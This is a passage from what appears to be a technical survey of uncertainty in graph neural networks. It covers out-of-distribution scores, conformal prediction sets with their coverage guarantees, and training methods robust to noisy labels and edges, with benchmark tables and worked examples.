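| Ensemble | 0.48 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.74 / 0.30 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.76 / 0.44 |
| CredalLJ | 0.71 / 0.60 | 0.66 / 0.64 | 0.72 / 0.78 | 0.87 / 0.71 | 0.83 / 0.22 |
| Random-set | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.86 / 0.75 | 0.89 / 0.89 |

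GNNSafe is among the best methods on the homophilic graphs but worse than random guessing on Patents and ArXiv. Its averaging step, which blends each node's energy with its neighbours' energies, can cause such failures. Suppose unfamiliar nodes have an energy of −1, familiar nodes have an energy of −3, and each kind links only to the other. Giving equal weight to a node's own energy and its neighbours' average brings both kinds to −2, and giving the neighbours any more weight reverses the ranking.

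CredalLJ and the random-set network do better on most of the heterophilic graphs, but using all the layers is not enough by itself. Tolloso and Bacciu also scored nodes by their distance to the nearest training nodes, using the same joined representations. This score reached 0.70 on Chameleon but only 0.47 on Patents and 0.32 on Coauthor. Chameleon is also a doubtful benchmark, because some of its nodes have duplicates in both the training and test sets. CaGCN, which Wang and colleagues designed for calibration rather than detection, scored 0.96 on Coauthor, higher than any method in the table.

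Methods that give two uncertainty scores have an advantage in such comparisons, because a reader can pick the better score after seeing the results. In practice, users must choose a score without knowing which is better. On Chameleon, the ensemble's epistemic score gets 0.30, while the aleatoric score gets 0.74. Choosing between them requires some examples of unfamiliar nodes, which can also be used for training, as a later section describes.

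## Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Unlike the scores described so far, *conformal prediction* comes with a guarantee: it replaces the single predicted label with a set of labels that contains the true label at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%. It works with any trained network, even one with poor probabilities, although a poor network leads to larger sets.

### From scores to sets

The usual version, *split conformal prediction*, needs some labelled nodes that nobody used in training, called the calibration nodes. It also needs a score $s(v,y)$ for how badly a label $y$ fits a node $v$. The simplest score is one minus the probability that the network gives to the label. With $n$ calibration nodes and an allowed miss rate of $\alpha$, the steps are:

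1. Compute the score of the true label for every calibration node.
2. Sort these scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $\tau$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.
3. For a new node, compute the score of every possible label and keep the labels that score at most $\tau$.

With 99 calibration nodes and a target of 90%, $k$ is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.75, a label stays in the set when its probability is at least 0.25. The table shows the sets for three papers when there are three classes.

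| Probabilities of the three classes | Labels in the set |
|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | first |
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | first and second |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | all three |

If the threshold were 0.40, a label would need a probability of at least 0.60 to be included, and the last two papers would have empty sets, which count as misses. Empty sets can appear when the network is accurate enough to reach the coverage target despite these misses.

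*Coverage* is the share of test nodes whose set contains the true label, and *set size* is the average number of labels in a set. Neither measure is informative alone, because a set that lists every label always contains the true one.

Zargarbashi, Antonelli and Bojchevski (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Graph Neural Networks*, note that prediction sets built with the simple score tend to cover easy nodes too often and hard nodes too rarely. Many researchers therefore use *adaptive prediction sets* (APS). The APS score of a label is the total probability of the labels more likely than it, plus a random share of its own probability. For the second paper in the table, the second label scores between 0.50 and 0.90.

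### What the guarantee requires

Maneriker, Vadlamani and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction*, give the standard theorem for the set $C(v)$ of a new node $v$ with true label $y$:

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\bigl(y \in C(v)\bigr) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The upper bound also requires that no two scores are equal. The proof ranks the score of the new node's true label together with the 99 calibration scores. If this score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, its rank is 90 or lower with probability 0.90. In that case, the score is at most $\tau$, so the prediction set contains the true label.

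Three premises make all ranks equally likely:

- The score function does not depend on the labels of the calibration or test nodes. If the network trained on the calibration labels, those nodes would have unusually low scores and the threshold would be too low.
- The score function treats calibration and test nodes alike. Standard GNNs meet this condition because they ignore the order of the nodes.
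- The calibration and test nodes are *exchangeable*, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Drawing the calibration nodes at random ensures this.

The network need not be accurate or calibrated, and the graph need not be homophilic.

The probability in the theorem is also an average over possible draws of calibration nodes, so coverage for one particular draw may be higher or lower. With 99 calibration nodes and many test nodes, coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With 999 calibration nodes, the standard deviation is 1 point.

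### Why dependent nodes can still be exchangeable

Linked nodes are not independent, and in the transductive setting the network uses the test nodes' features during training. Zargarbashi and colleagues, and Huang, Jin and colleagues (2023) in *Uncertainty Quantification over Graph with Conformalized Graph Neural Networks*, proved that the guarantee still holds on a fixed graph with a random split. Once the graph, features, labels and trained network are fixed, the score of each remaining node's true label is fixed too. Only the selection of scores for the calibration set is random.

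The four diabetes papers illustrate this. Suppose the weights $W$ were learned from other papers, and someone picks one of the four at random as the test paper and calibrates on the other three. The scores of the true labels are 0.07 for A, 0.31 for B, 0.04 for C and less than 0.01 for D. For a target of 75%, $k$ is 3, so the threshold is the largest of the three calibration scores. The set contains the true label unless the test paper is B, which happens one time in four. Coverage is therefore exactly 75%, even though the network passes messages between the papers.

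The guarantee fails if the choice is not random. If someone calibrates on A, C and D because their subjects are obvious and then tests on B, coverage is zero. A bank would take a similar risk if it calibrated only on accounts that customers had complained about and applied the threshold to all accounts. Tampering can also break the guarantee, as a later section explains.

New nodes can also break the coverage guarantee. Zargarbashi and colleagues show that the guarantee holds if the calibration and test nodes all join the graph together after training. It can fail if test nodes arrive after calibration, because a new node may join the graph close enough to a calibration node to change that node's score. Later nodes also have more neighbours to draw on than the calibration nodes had.

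Xu, Lu and Giannakis (2026), in *Graph-Localized Coverage for Conformal Prediction on Inductive Graphs*, measured the loss of coverage on a stream of nodes. They trained a network on about 10% of a graph, calibrated on the first 200 arrivals and aimed for 90% coverage on the rest. DAPS, a graph method described below, reached only 73% coverage on CiteSeer and 83% on PubMed. The graph had grown around the later nodes, which were otherwise no harder than the earlier ones because the nodes arrived in random order.

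Clarkson (2023), in *Distribution Free Prediction Sets for Node Classification*, addresses this setting with NAPS, which weights calibration scores by network structure. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested a version that used only calibration nodes directly linked to the test node. With about 5% of CoraML's nodes used for calibration, 79% of the test nodes had no such neighbour, so this version could not produce a set for them. In the CiteSeer stream, NAPS reached 100% coverage, but its sets contained an average of 5.98 of the six classes.

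### Coverage and calibrated confidence

A coverage guarantee applies to prediction sets, while calibration applies to the probability of a single predicted class, and neither implies the other. With two classes and the simple score, applying a single temperature changes every confidence but keeps the scores in the same order. The sets therefore stay the same whether the temperature makes the network well calibrated or badly over-confident.

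Huang and colleagues tested whether calibrated probabilities give the right coverage without a conformal threshold. For each node, they added labels from the most likely downwards until the probabilities summed to 95%. After calibration with temperature scaling, CaGCN or GATS, these sets covered about 90% of nodes on PubMed and about 97% on Physics, a co-author network. Coverage may differ from 95% because the sets depend on the probabilities of all the classes, while calibration usually concerns only the top one.

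Sets with one label can also be right less often than the overall coverage. Suppose there are two classes, the overall coverage is 90%, and half the nodes get both labels. Those sets are always right, so the single-label sets need to be right only 80% of the time. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest processing single-label sets automatically and sending the rest to an expert. Anyone who does this should measure the accuracy of the single-label sets separately, because the 90% guarantee does not apply to them alone.

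### Using the graph to shrink the sets

Any score that meets the premises gives valid coverage, so designers can concentrate on making the sets small. DAPS (*diffusion adaptive prediction sets*), the method of Zargarbashi and colleagues, blends each node's score for a label with the average of its neighbours' scores for that label:

$$\hat{s}(v,y) = (1-\lambda)\,s(v,y) + \frac{\lambda}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u\in N(v)} s(u,y)$$

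Suppose a paper has a score of 0.5 for both types of diabetes, and its neighbours average 0.1 for type 1 and 0.9 for type 2. With $\lambda = 0.5$, its scores become 0.3 and 0.7. If the threshold is 0.6, the set shrinks from two labels to one. The diffusion uses no true labels from the calibration or test nodes, so the guarantee still holds.

If the paper's true label is type 2, however, diffusion raises that label's score. When this happens to many calibration nodes, the threshold rises and sets grow across the whole graph. Zargarbashi and colleagues prove that diffusion brings a node's class probabilities closer to the true ones if its neighbours' average error, plus an allowance for real differences between linked nodes, is below the node's own error. With a GCN, DAPS sets were smaller than APS sets by 0.50 labels on CoraML and 0.40 on CiteSeer, but larger by 0.02 on PubMed. DAPS barely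 changed accuracy, so the smaller sets came from better scores for the less likely labels.

CF-GNN, from Huang and colleagues, trains a second GNN to correct the first network's probabilities, learning how to use each node's neighbours to do so. To train it, the method splits some of the calibration nodes into a mock calibration set and a mock test set, then minimises a smooth estimate of the size of the prediction sets for the mock test nodes (a later section covers such objectives). It sets the real threshold using the remaining calibration nodes. At a coverage target of 95%, the average prediction set shrank from 3.80 labels to 1.76 on Cora, from 3.86 to 0.99 on CiteSeer and from 1.60 to 1.29 on PubMed.

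The starting figures may be too high because the baseline was APS without its random term, and Maneriker and colleagues warn that leaving out this term can make sets larger. On Cora, Huang and colleagues got sets averaging 1.82 labels from GATS, close to CF-GNN's 1.76, but they tuned GATS to reach 95% coverage using the test labels, which are not available in practice. In *GRAPHLCP*, Baghershahi, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a simple score instead of APS for all methods and aimed for 90% coverage. On the Computers network, the sets averaged 3.56 labels with CF-GNN and 1.08 with plain split conformal prediction. Much of CF-GNN's advantage therefore seems to depend on the score it starts from.

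Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *HeAD-CP*, adapt diffusion to heterophilic graphs. Their "signed" variant estimates each node's local homophily $h_v$ from the network's predicted labels and replaces $\lambda$ with

$$\gamma_v = \gamma_{\max}(2h_v-1), \qquad h_v = \frac{\text{neighbours with the same predicted label}+1}{\text{neighbours}+2}$$

With $\gamma_{\max} = 0.5$, a node whose four neighbours all agree with it has $h_v = 5/6$ and $\gamma_v = 1/3$, so its scores move towards theirs. If all four disagree, $\gamma_v$ is −1/3 and the node's scores move away from theirs. The "edge" variant sets the direction separately for each neighbour, and the v3 variant adds a correction to ordinary DAPS. Every variant achieved at least 90% coverage in every test. The table gives average set sizes, and its HeAD-CP column shows the variant that did best on each graph.

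| Graph | Homophily | APS | DAPS | Best HeAD-CP variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-Empire | 0.05 | 8.54 | 9.40 | 8.49 (signed) |
| Texas | 0.06 | 2.88 | 3.18 | 2.86 (signed) |
| Chameleon | 0.23 | 3.04 | 3.14 | 3.02 (edge) |
| PubMed | 0.80 | 1.56 | 1.44 | 1.45 (v3) |
| Cora | 0.81 | 1.89 | 1.52 | 1.49 (v3) |

HeAD-CP avoids the harm that DAPS does on heterophilic graphs, but switching diffusion off works almost as well. HeAD-CP's sets on these graphs are less than 1% smaller than those of APS, which computes scores without using the edges. Users also have to choose a variant without seeing these results. Phan and Nguyen tried an automatic rule that uses no labels, and it selected the signed variant for nine of their ten graphs. On Cora, that variant's sets average 1.69 labels, which is larger than those of DAPS. Overall, the rule achieved 67% of the gain from always choosing the best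 variant, and its improvement over DAPS was not statistically significant.

### When 90% overall means 70% in one region

Suppose a graph has 800 papers whose neighbours share their subject and 200 papers on the border between subjects. With a single threshold, the prediction sets contain the true label for 760 of the first group (95%) and 140 of the second (70%). Overall coverage is 900 out of 1,000, which meets the 90% target, but someone who works mainly with the border papers will find the true label missing about three times in ten.

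This pattern occurs in real graphs. Baghershahi and colleagues found that plain split conformal prediction covers nodes with low homophily much less often than the target rate, even though the prediction sets for these nodes are generally no smaller than those for other nodes.

If the two regions are known in advance, each can have its own threshold, and the guarantee then holds in both. Maneriker and colleagues describe the same idea with a threshold for each class. Each threshold is then based on fewer calibration nodes. If 20 of the 99 calibration nodes lie on the border, coverage there varies with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points instead of 3. With fewer than nine nodes, $k$ exceeds $n$, so no finite threshold can guarantee 90% and every set must include every label. The extreme case, a guarantee for each individual node, is impossible without strong assumptions about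 the data, as Zargarbashi and colleagues note.

GRAPHLCP, the method of Baghershahi and colleagues, avoids fixed regions by giving nearby calibration nodes more weight. It first adds edges between nodes with similar representations, so that sparse areas have more connections. A short random walk from the test node then selects an *anchor* node. Each calibration node is weighted by its closeness to the anchor, measured by personalised PageRank. The threshold is the score below which 90% of the total weight lies. The test node also has a weight, and the method treats its unknown score as infinite, so the set includes every label if this weight exceeds 10% of the total.

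The method keeps the overall 90% guarantee. Baghershahi and colleagues also prove bounds that motivate using graph distance, but they state that these bounds do not establish local coverage in the transductive setting. The evidence for local coverage is therefore experimental. They measured *worst-slab coverage*, the lowest coverage among sufficiently large groups of nodes that lie between two parallel planes in feature space, and searched 100 random directions for such groups. A search for the worst group will usually find one below 90% by chance, so the comparison between methods matters more than how far each one is from 90%.

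| Graph | Worst-slab coverage, plain | Worst-slab coverage, GRAPHLCP | Set size, plain | Set size, GRAPHLCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.09 | 1.82 |
| Computers | 0.72 | 0.80 | 1.08 | 4.33 |
| DBLP | 0.75 | 0.81 | 1.16 | 1.81 |
| CoraML | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.10 |

Local coverage improved on all four graphs, but on Computers the sets became four times as large. CalLCP, an earlier local method not specific to graphs, reached 0.79 on PubMed with sets averaging only 1.15 labels, but it did not finish within three days on Computers or DBLP. GRAPHLCP did better at predicting numbers. On Education, a geographic network, it raised worst-slab coverage from 0.61 to 0.75 without lengthening the average interval.

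The evidence on CF-GNN's local coverage is mixed. Huang and colleagues searched Cora for poorly covered groups of nodes with similar PageRank, a measure of how central a node is. With a target of 95%, coverage in the worst group was 78% with APS and 94% with CF-GNN. Baghershahi and colleagues found that CF-GNN's worst-slab coverage on PubMed was 63%, compared with 71% for the plain method. The two tests used different scores and defined groups differently.

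### Correcting the threshold as labels arrive

GLocalCP, the method of Xu and colleagues, is for nodes that arrive one at a time, and it needs the true label after every prediction. After each node, it changes a global threshold $q$ by

$$q_{\text{new}} = q + \eta\,(\text{miss}-\alpha)$$

where "miss" is 1 if the set left out the true label and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and the step size $\eta = 0.05$ used in the experiments, a miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and a hit lowers it by 0.005. The threshold therefore settles only when there are nine hits for every miss. A second, local threshold makes the same change in proportion to how similar a node's representation is to the one just tested. Repeated misses on border papers thus raise the threshold mainly for papers like them. The method also divides each score by an uncertainty estimate from Monte Carlo dropout, which makes the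 sets smaller.

Xu and colleagues prove that the overall miss rate approaches 10% for any sequence of nodes, without exchangeability. The gap shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of nodes so far. They prove the same kind of bound for the *local* miss rate, an average that gives more weight to nodes similar to a chosen point. The local bound still doesn't guarantee a 10% miss rate for each node, class or group a user might name.

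With the experimental settings, the overall bound is about $9.6/\sqrt{N}$, or 10 percentage points after 10,000 nodes. The local bound is about 3,000 times larger, so it would take roughly a billion nodes to rule out even the largest possible gap. Xu and colleagues describe the factor that makes the local bound so large as a worst case that does not reflect actual performance.

The measured gaps were far smaller. In the table, the local gap is the largest difference, in percentage points, between the local miss rate and 10% at 64 test points. The middle column shows results with the global threshold and the uncertainty estimate but without the local threshold.

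| Stream | DAPS: coverage, size | GLocalCP: coverage, size | Local gap, DAPS | Local gap, global threshold only | Local gap, GLocalCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 0.73, 2.1 | 0.90, 3.0 | 19.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Computers | 0.87, 1.5 | 0.90, 1.5 | 11.9 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Roman-Empire | 0.76, 5.4 | 0.90, 5.4 | 22.2 | 4.7 | 1.8 |

Most of the improvement over DAPS comes from updating the global threshold with new labels, which DAPS does not do. The local threshold cuts the remaining gap by more than half. The test also favours GLocalCP, because both measure similarity in the same way. If border papers have similar representations to ordinary papers, both the method and the test will average over the two groups, and coverage of 70% on the border could go unnoticed.

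## Training with noisy labels and noisy edges

Unlike calibration and prediction sets, which leave the trained network unchanged, the methods in this section change the training objective so that mistakes in the training data do less harm.

A network trained with ordinary cross-entropy eventually fits the wrong labels, because the loss for a wrong label reaches zero only when the network predicts that label with certainty. Early in training, the correct labels dominate because they are more numerous and reinforce one another. As the network fits them, their gradients shrink, and the wrong labels account for a growing share of the remaining gradient. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data*, observed this order on a graph of history books, where the correctly labelled books had clearly lower losses than the mislabelled ones after about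 nine epochs. *Unified Robust Training for Graph Neural Networks against Label Noise* (2021) reports that GCNs end up fitting the wrong labels completely. Cora has 1,433 word features and usually only 140 labelled papers, so some combination of words can nearly always reproduce every label, including the wrong ones.

A wrong label can change a GCN's predictions for neighbouring nodes, even though labels do not pass along the edges. Suppose someone wrongly labels paper A, from the example of the four diabetes papers, as type 2, and A's abstract contains a rare word that the other three lack. The network can fit the wrong label by giving that word a large weight towards type 2. If training raises A's probability of type 2 to 0.93 in this way, B's probability of type 1 falls from 0.69 to 0.03, because B's representation includes A's words. The predictions for C and D do not change, because a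 single layer passes A's words only to its direct neighbours.

*NoisyGL* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) measured this spread after changing 30% of the labels to random other classes. The table gives a GCN's percentage accuracy on unlabelled nodes.

| Data set (average neighbours) | Next to a correct label | Next to no label | Next to a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (3.9) | 81 | 72 | 52 |
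| CiteSeer (2.7) | 75 | 58 | 16 |
| Photo (31.1) | 92 | 90 | 87 |

The errors were random, so the wrong labels probably caused the gap between the first and last columns. The gap is small on Photo because its nodes have many labelled neighbours. With two classes and 30% of labels wrong, a single labelled neighbour of the same class has the wrong label 30% of the time, but the majority label is wrong 16% of the time among five such neighbours and 5% of the time among fifteen.

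### Changing the loss

*A Survey of Graph Neural Networks in Real world* (2024) sorts the remedies into loss correction and label correction. Loss correction needs a *label-transition matrix* $T$, whose entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that annotators record class $j$ when the true class is $i$. If they flip 20% of labels between two classes,

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

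*Forward correction* converts the network's prediction $p$ for the true class into a prediction for the recorded label $\tilde{y}$, and takes the cross-entropy of that:

$$\ell_{\text{forward}} = -\ln\,(T^{\top}p)_{\tilde{y}}$$

A prediction of 0.90 for type 1 becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If 74% of similar papers are labeled type 1, ordinary cross-entropy is lowest at a prediction of 0.74, while the forward loss is lowest at 0.90, the correct value. After training, one uses $p$ and discards $T$.

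*Backward correction* changes the losses instead. It computes the ordinary loss for every possible label, puts these in a vector $\ell(p)$ and multiplies by the inverse matrix:

$$\ell_{\text{backward}} = (T^{-1}\ell(p))_{\tilde{y}}$$

*Bounded losses* do not need the matrix. The simplest is $1-p_{\tilde{y}}$, which never exceeds 1, even when the model gives the label almost no probability. If 20% of labels are flipped and the model gives a paper's true class probability $p$, the average loss is $0.8(1-p) + 0.2p = 0.2 + 0.6(1-p)$. The noise multiplies the clean loss $1-p$ by 0.6 and adds a constant, so the best prediction stays the same.

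The table shows each loss for a type 1 paper when the network gives type 1 a probability of 0.90. The last column shows the size of the gradient with respect to each logit when the label is wrong.

| Loss | Recorded as type 1 | Recorded as type 2 | Average with 20% flips | Gradient from wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Forward | 0.30 | 1.35 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
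| Backward | −0.63 | 3.03 | 0.11 | 1.23 |
| $1-p$ | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

The backward loss averages exactly 0.11, the loss the paper would have with its true label. But a wrong label pushes the model toward the wrong class even more strongly than before, and the method relies on the correct labels of many similar papers to cancel this effect. The loss for a correct label also falls without limit as $p$ approaches 1. Both properties are dangerous when each class has 20 labels.

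Both corrections assume that $T$ is known and that every node in a class has the same chance of being mislabeled. Suppose half the papers are hard and half are easy, and annotators mislabel 40% of the hard ones and none of the easy ones. The average error rate is still 20%, but only 60% of hard type 1 papers have the right label, and forward correction turns this into a prediction of 0.67 instead of 1. Estimating $T$ is also difficult. Cora has seven classes, so $T$ has 42 off-diagonal entries, and 30% noise on 140 labels produces about 42 wrong labels, an average of one per entry. In NoisyGL, methods that learned the matrix typically learned a nearly diagonal one, which leaves the loss almost unchanged.

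The loss $1-p$ needs no matrix, but its guarantee assumes that label errors are spread evenly across the other classes and that the correct label remains the most common. The network also learns slowly from difficult nodes with this loss. If it gives a correct label a probability of only 0.07, the gradient is 0.07, compared with 0.93 for cross-entropy. Practical versions therefore combine a bounded loss with another loss. Symmetric cross-entropy adds a multiple of $1-p$ to ordinary cross-entropy, while active passive loss adds it to a rescaled cross-entropy that cannot exceed 1.

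### Checking labels against the neighbours

A third approach keeps the cross-entropy but multiplies each node's loss by a weight $w_i$, which should be small if the label is probably wrong:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i w_i \ln p_i(\tilde{y}_i)$$

The weight can come from the loss, since wrong labels are slower to fit. Kim and colleagues tested this on ten data sets by using the loss of a GraphSAGE network (described below) to separate right from wrong labels. The average loss over all of training gave an ROC-AUC of 0.60. The loss at the best point in training gave 0.75, but finding that point requires knowing which labels are wrong.

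UnionNET, which Li and colleagues describe in *Unified Robust Training for Graph Neural Networks against Label Noise*, uses random walks to collect the labels around a node and estimates the probability of each class from them. If four of the five labels near a node are type 2, a type 1 label looks doubtful. UnionNET gives such a node less weight and corrects its label. *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (2025) instead uses a small set of trusted labels. It estimates, without retraining, how leaving out each training node would change the network, and relabels the nodes that appear to do harm. This method relies less on neighbouring nodes but assumes that someone has checked the trusted set.

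NRGNN works on the shortage of labels as well as the errors. It trains three parts together:

- An edge predictor learns from the existing graph which nodes tend to link, and then connects unlabelled nodes to similar labelled ones.
- A second network predicts classes for the unlabelled nodes, and its most confident predictions become *pseudo-labels*, which training treats as if they were real labels.
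- The final classifier trains on the denser graph with both kinds of label.

The objective is a weighted sum of the three losses, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{edge}} + \beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{pseudo}}$, with hyperparameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The extra edges and labels make a node depend less on any single label. In NoisyGL, NRGNN's accuracy on Cora nodes next to a wrong label was 79%, compared with the GCN's 52%. On Photo, where nodes already have many neighbours, it was 82%, below the GCN's 87%. NRGNN was also less accurate than the GCN on Photo nodes next to a correct label.

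UnionNET assumes that nearby nodes usually share a class, and NRGNN assumes that similar nodes do. If type 1 papers cited only type 2 papers and vice versa, every correct label would differ from those of all its neighbours, and a flipped label would match them. A method that relies on such matches would then discard the correct labels and keep the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues found a milder form of this on Washington, a network of university web pages where on average only 16% of a page's neighbours share its class. Mislabelled pages there matched their neighbours more often than correctly labelled ones did. They conclude that heterophilic graphs may need a different or even opposite rule. Such a rule would depend on which classes normally link to which, and noisy labels make that harder to learn too.

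Changing the architecture avoids the need for a rule. GraphSAGE uses separate weights for a node's own features and for the average of its neighbours' features, so training can reduce the neighbours' influence where they are uninformative. A GCN applies the same weights to both.

### What the benchmarks found

NoisyGL compares a plain GCN with seven general methods for handling label noise and ten designed for graphs, on eight data sets. Wang and colleagues corrupted both the training and validation labels, which is realistic, and tested on the original test labels. Noisy held-out labels also affect calibration, which a later section covers. The two main types of noise were *uniform noise*, which changes a label to any other class with equal probability, and *pair noise*, which always changes it to the same partner class.

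Without added noise, the GCN's accuracy on Cora was 81%. With uniform noise it fell to 79%, 71% and 54% as the noise rate rose to 10%, 30% and 50%. With pair noise it fell to 76%, 65% and 44%. At a rate of 50%, uniform noise on seven classes leaves the right label six times as common as any other. Pair noise at that rate makes the right class and its partner equally common, so the labels alone can't be used to identify the right one, whatever the loss function.

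The table shows accuracy in percent with 30% noise.

| Data set, noise | GCN | Forward | Backward | Active passive | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, uniform | 71.1 | 72.5 | 72.1 | 72.4 | 71.2 |
| Cora, pair | 65.4 | 66.0 | 65.6 | 66.0 | 67.0 |
| Computers, uniform | 77.3 | 49.0 | 30.2 | 79.3 | 77.0 |
| Computers, pair | 71.0 | 60.1 | 32.3 | 74.0 | 72.9 |
| Flickr, uniform | 49.8 | 21.5 | 23.9 | 45.6 | 22.7 |

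On Cora, every gain was smaller than the variation between runs, about 4 to 7 points. On Computers, active passive loss helped a little, but backward correction did very badly. Its accuracy varied by 25 to 29 points between runs, as one would expect from a loss with no lower limit. On Flickr, a heterophilic social network, forward correction reached only 29% and symmetric cross-entropy 32% even with clean labels, compared with the GCN's 58%, so the failures there have less to do with noise. The benchmark used the same settings for all the general methods, and some methods may have needed different ones. It also did not test forward correction with the true matrix, so the results show how hard the matrix is to estimate more than whether the formula works.

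None of the ten graph methods beat the GCN on Flickr. At least one did on each of the other data sets, but no method did well on all of them. NRGNN clearly helped only on Cora, CiteSeer and DBLP, which are sparse.

Label noise did far less damage in the synthetic graphs of *From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure*, where noise in 30% of the labels raised a GCN's mean squared error only from 3.49 to 3.65. But each node had only six features and the label errors averaged out to zero, so the network had little ability to fit the errors and they could do little harm.

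Kim and colleagues object that real annotators do not err at random. For their benchmark, BeGIN, they had GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, label the text of each node, and used its mistakes as the noise. For example, it put the book *Islam: A Concise Introduction* under "Middle East", while the original data had it under "World". On a network of products, this noise reduced GraphSAGE's accuracy from 82% to 66%, while the same amount of uniform noise reduced it only to 77%. The model's errors concentrate on a few plausible wrong classes, so they reinforce one another. Some of the drop may not reflect errors, since "Middle East" is a defensible label for that book.

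Kim and colleagues tuned every method separately on each data set. The table gives accuracy in percent when the labels contain the language model's errors, which affect 25% to 58% of them. CLNode is a graph method that trains on easy nodes first and adds harder ones later. RNCGLN combines several techniques, including attention and a loss that compares different views of the same node.

| Method | Cora-ML | Six homophilic graphs | Four heterophilic graphs |
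|---|---|---|---|
| Features only, no edges | 65.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| GCN | 71.5 | 60.5 | 38.2 |
| GraphSAGE | 70.3 | 61.0 | 57.7 |
| GCN, forward correction | 69.4 | 49.6 | 35.8 |
| GCN, symmetric cross-entropy | 73.4 | 62.2 | 36.2 |
| CLNode | 73.0 | 62.9 | 33.7 |
| NRGNN | 68.8 | 58.7 | 51.0 |
| RNCGLN | 66.5 | out of memory | 60.9 |

NRGNN performed worse than plain training on Cora-ML, a network similar to those where it did well in NoisyGL. The type of noise is a plausible reason. If an annotator mislabels a paper because it resembles another class, the similar papers that NRGNN connects it to may reinforce the mistake.

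On the heterophilic graphs, the choice of architecture mattered more than the choice of loss. GraphSAGE with ordinary cross-entropy beat the GCN by almost 20 points, and a network that ignored the edges beat it by 18. RNCGLN was better still on average, but these graphs have fewer than 300 nodes each, and its accuracy on one of them varied by 14 points between runs. It is also slow. In NoisyGL it took 67 times as long as a GCN on Cora and 2,946 times as long on DBLP. GraphSAGE is the better starting point for someone who does not know how homophilic a graph is.

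### Wrong labels on whole graphs

In graph-level tasks, a wrong label distorts the shared weights but cannot spread along edges, because each molecule is a separate graph. *Learning Graph Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2019) applied loss correction in this setting, training GraphSAGE and another standard network under uniform noise. The gap between training and test accuracy widened as the noise increased.

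Zhou and Ren (2025), in *Robust OOD Graph Learning via Mean Constraints and Noise Reduction*, replace the missing neighbours with similar graphs. The loss for graph $i$ gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\text{nearby training graphs with the same label}}{\text{nearby training graphs}}$$

so a graph that shares its label with eight of the ten graphs around it has a weight of 0.8. The weights counter a side effect of some methods for distribution shift, which concentrate on the examples with the highest loss and therefore on mislabelled ones.

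This weighting assumes that similar graphs share a class, but in chemistry they often don't, since a small change to a molecule can make it toxic. The weighting can also give correct labels from rare classes too little weight. In Zhou and Ren's synthetic data, most classes have 3,000 graphs and one has 300. Where the small class overlaps evenly with a large one, a correct label from the small class would get a weight of only 0.09. A plain share of neighbours does not adjust for class size, although Zhou and Ren intend the division to do so.

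### Training with wrong edges

NoisyGL and BeGIN corrupt only labels, so they do not rank methods for handling wrong edges. The simplest such method is random edge dropping, which deletes a new random share of the edges at every training step and uses all the edges at test time. This reduces overfitting because the network cannot rely on any single edge. But dropping removes correct and wrong edges at the same rate, so if 10% of the edges are wrong, about 10% of the remaining ones are too, and every wrong edge is back at test time. The method assumes only that the useful information is spread over many edges.

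Other methods learn which edges to keep. Li and colleagues describe networks that give each edge $(u,v)$ a probability $\pi_{uv}$ of staying, draw a smaller graph from these probabilities and train the classifier on it. A simple objective of this kind adds a charge for every edge:

$$\mathcal{L} + \beta\sum_{(u,v)}\pi_{uv}$$

Pruning removes edges that do not help the task, whether or not they are errors. In the four-paper example, with the weights $W$ fixed, the edge A–B lowers the total cross-entropy by 0.23, so pruning keeps it if $\beta$ is 0.1. The edge B–C raises the total by 0.37, so pruning removes it even though it is a genuine citation.

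The *graph information bottleneck* applies the same idea to everything the network takes from the graph, features included. It seeks a representation $Z$ that minimises

$$-I(Z;Y) + \beta\,I(Z;(\mathbf{A},\mathbf{X}))$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The first term rewards information about the label, and the second charges for all information about the graph. Neither is computable exactly for a real network, so training uses the cross-entropy in place of the first and an upper bound in place of the second. The method assumes that a small part of the graph is enough to predict the label. If $\beta$ is too large, it discards useful neighbours along with the noise.

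These objectives judge an edge by the recorded labels, so a wrong label can make a false edge look useful. If paper A is mislabelled as type 2, the false edge between A and D reduces A's loss from 2.70 to 0.41, and a pruning method would keep it. *Towards Robust Graph Neural Networks for Noisy Graphs with Sparse Labels* (2022) relies more on the features to learn a cleaner and denser graph, but this requires accurate features and linked nodes that resemble each other. Li and colleagues note that removing one kind of noise often requires another part of the data to be clean, and suggest treating errors in edges, features and labels together.

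## Training for graphs that differ from the training data

A network trained on accurate data can still learn a rule that stops working when the data change. Ordinary training, usually called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), allows this because it minimises the average loss, or *risk*, over the training data.

### How average-risk training learns a shortcut

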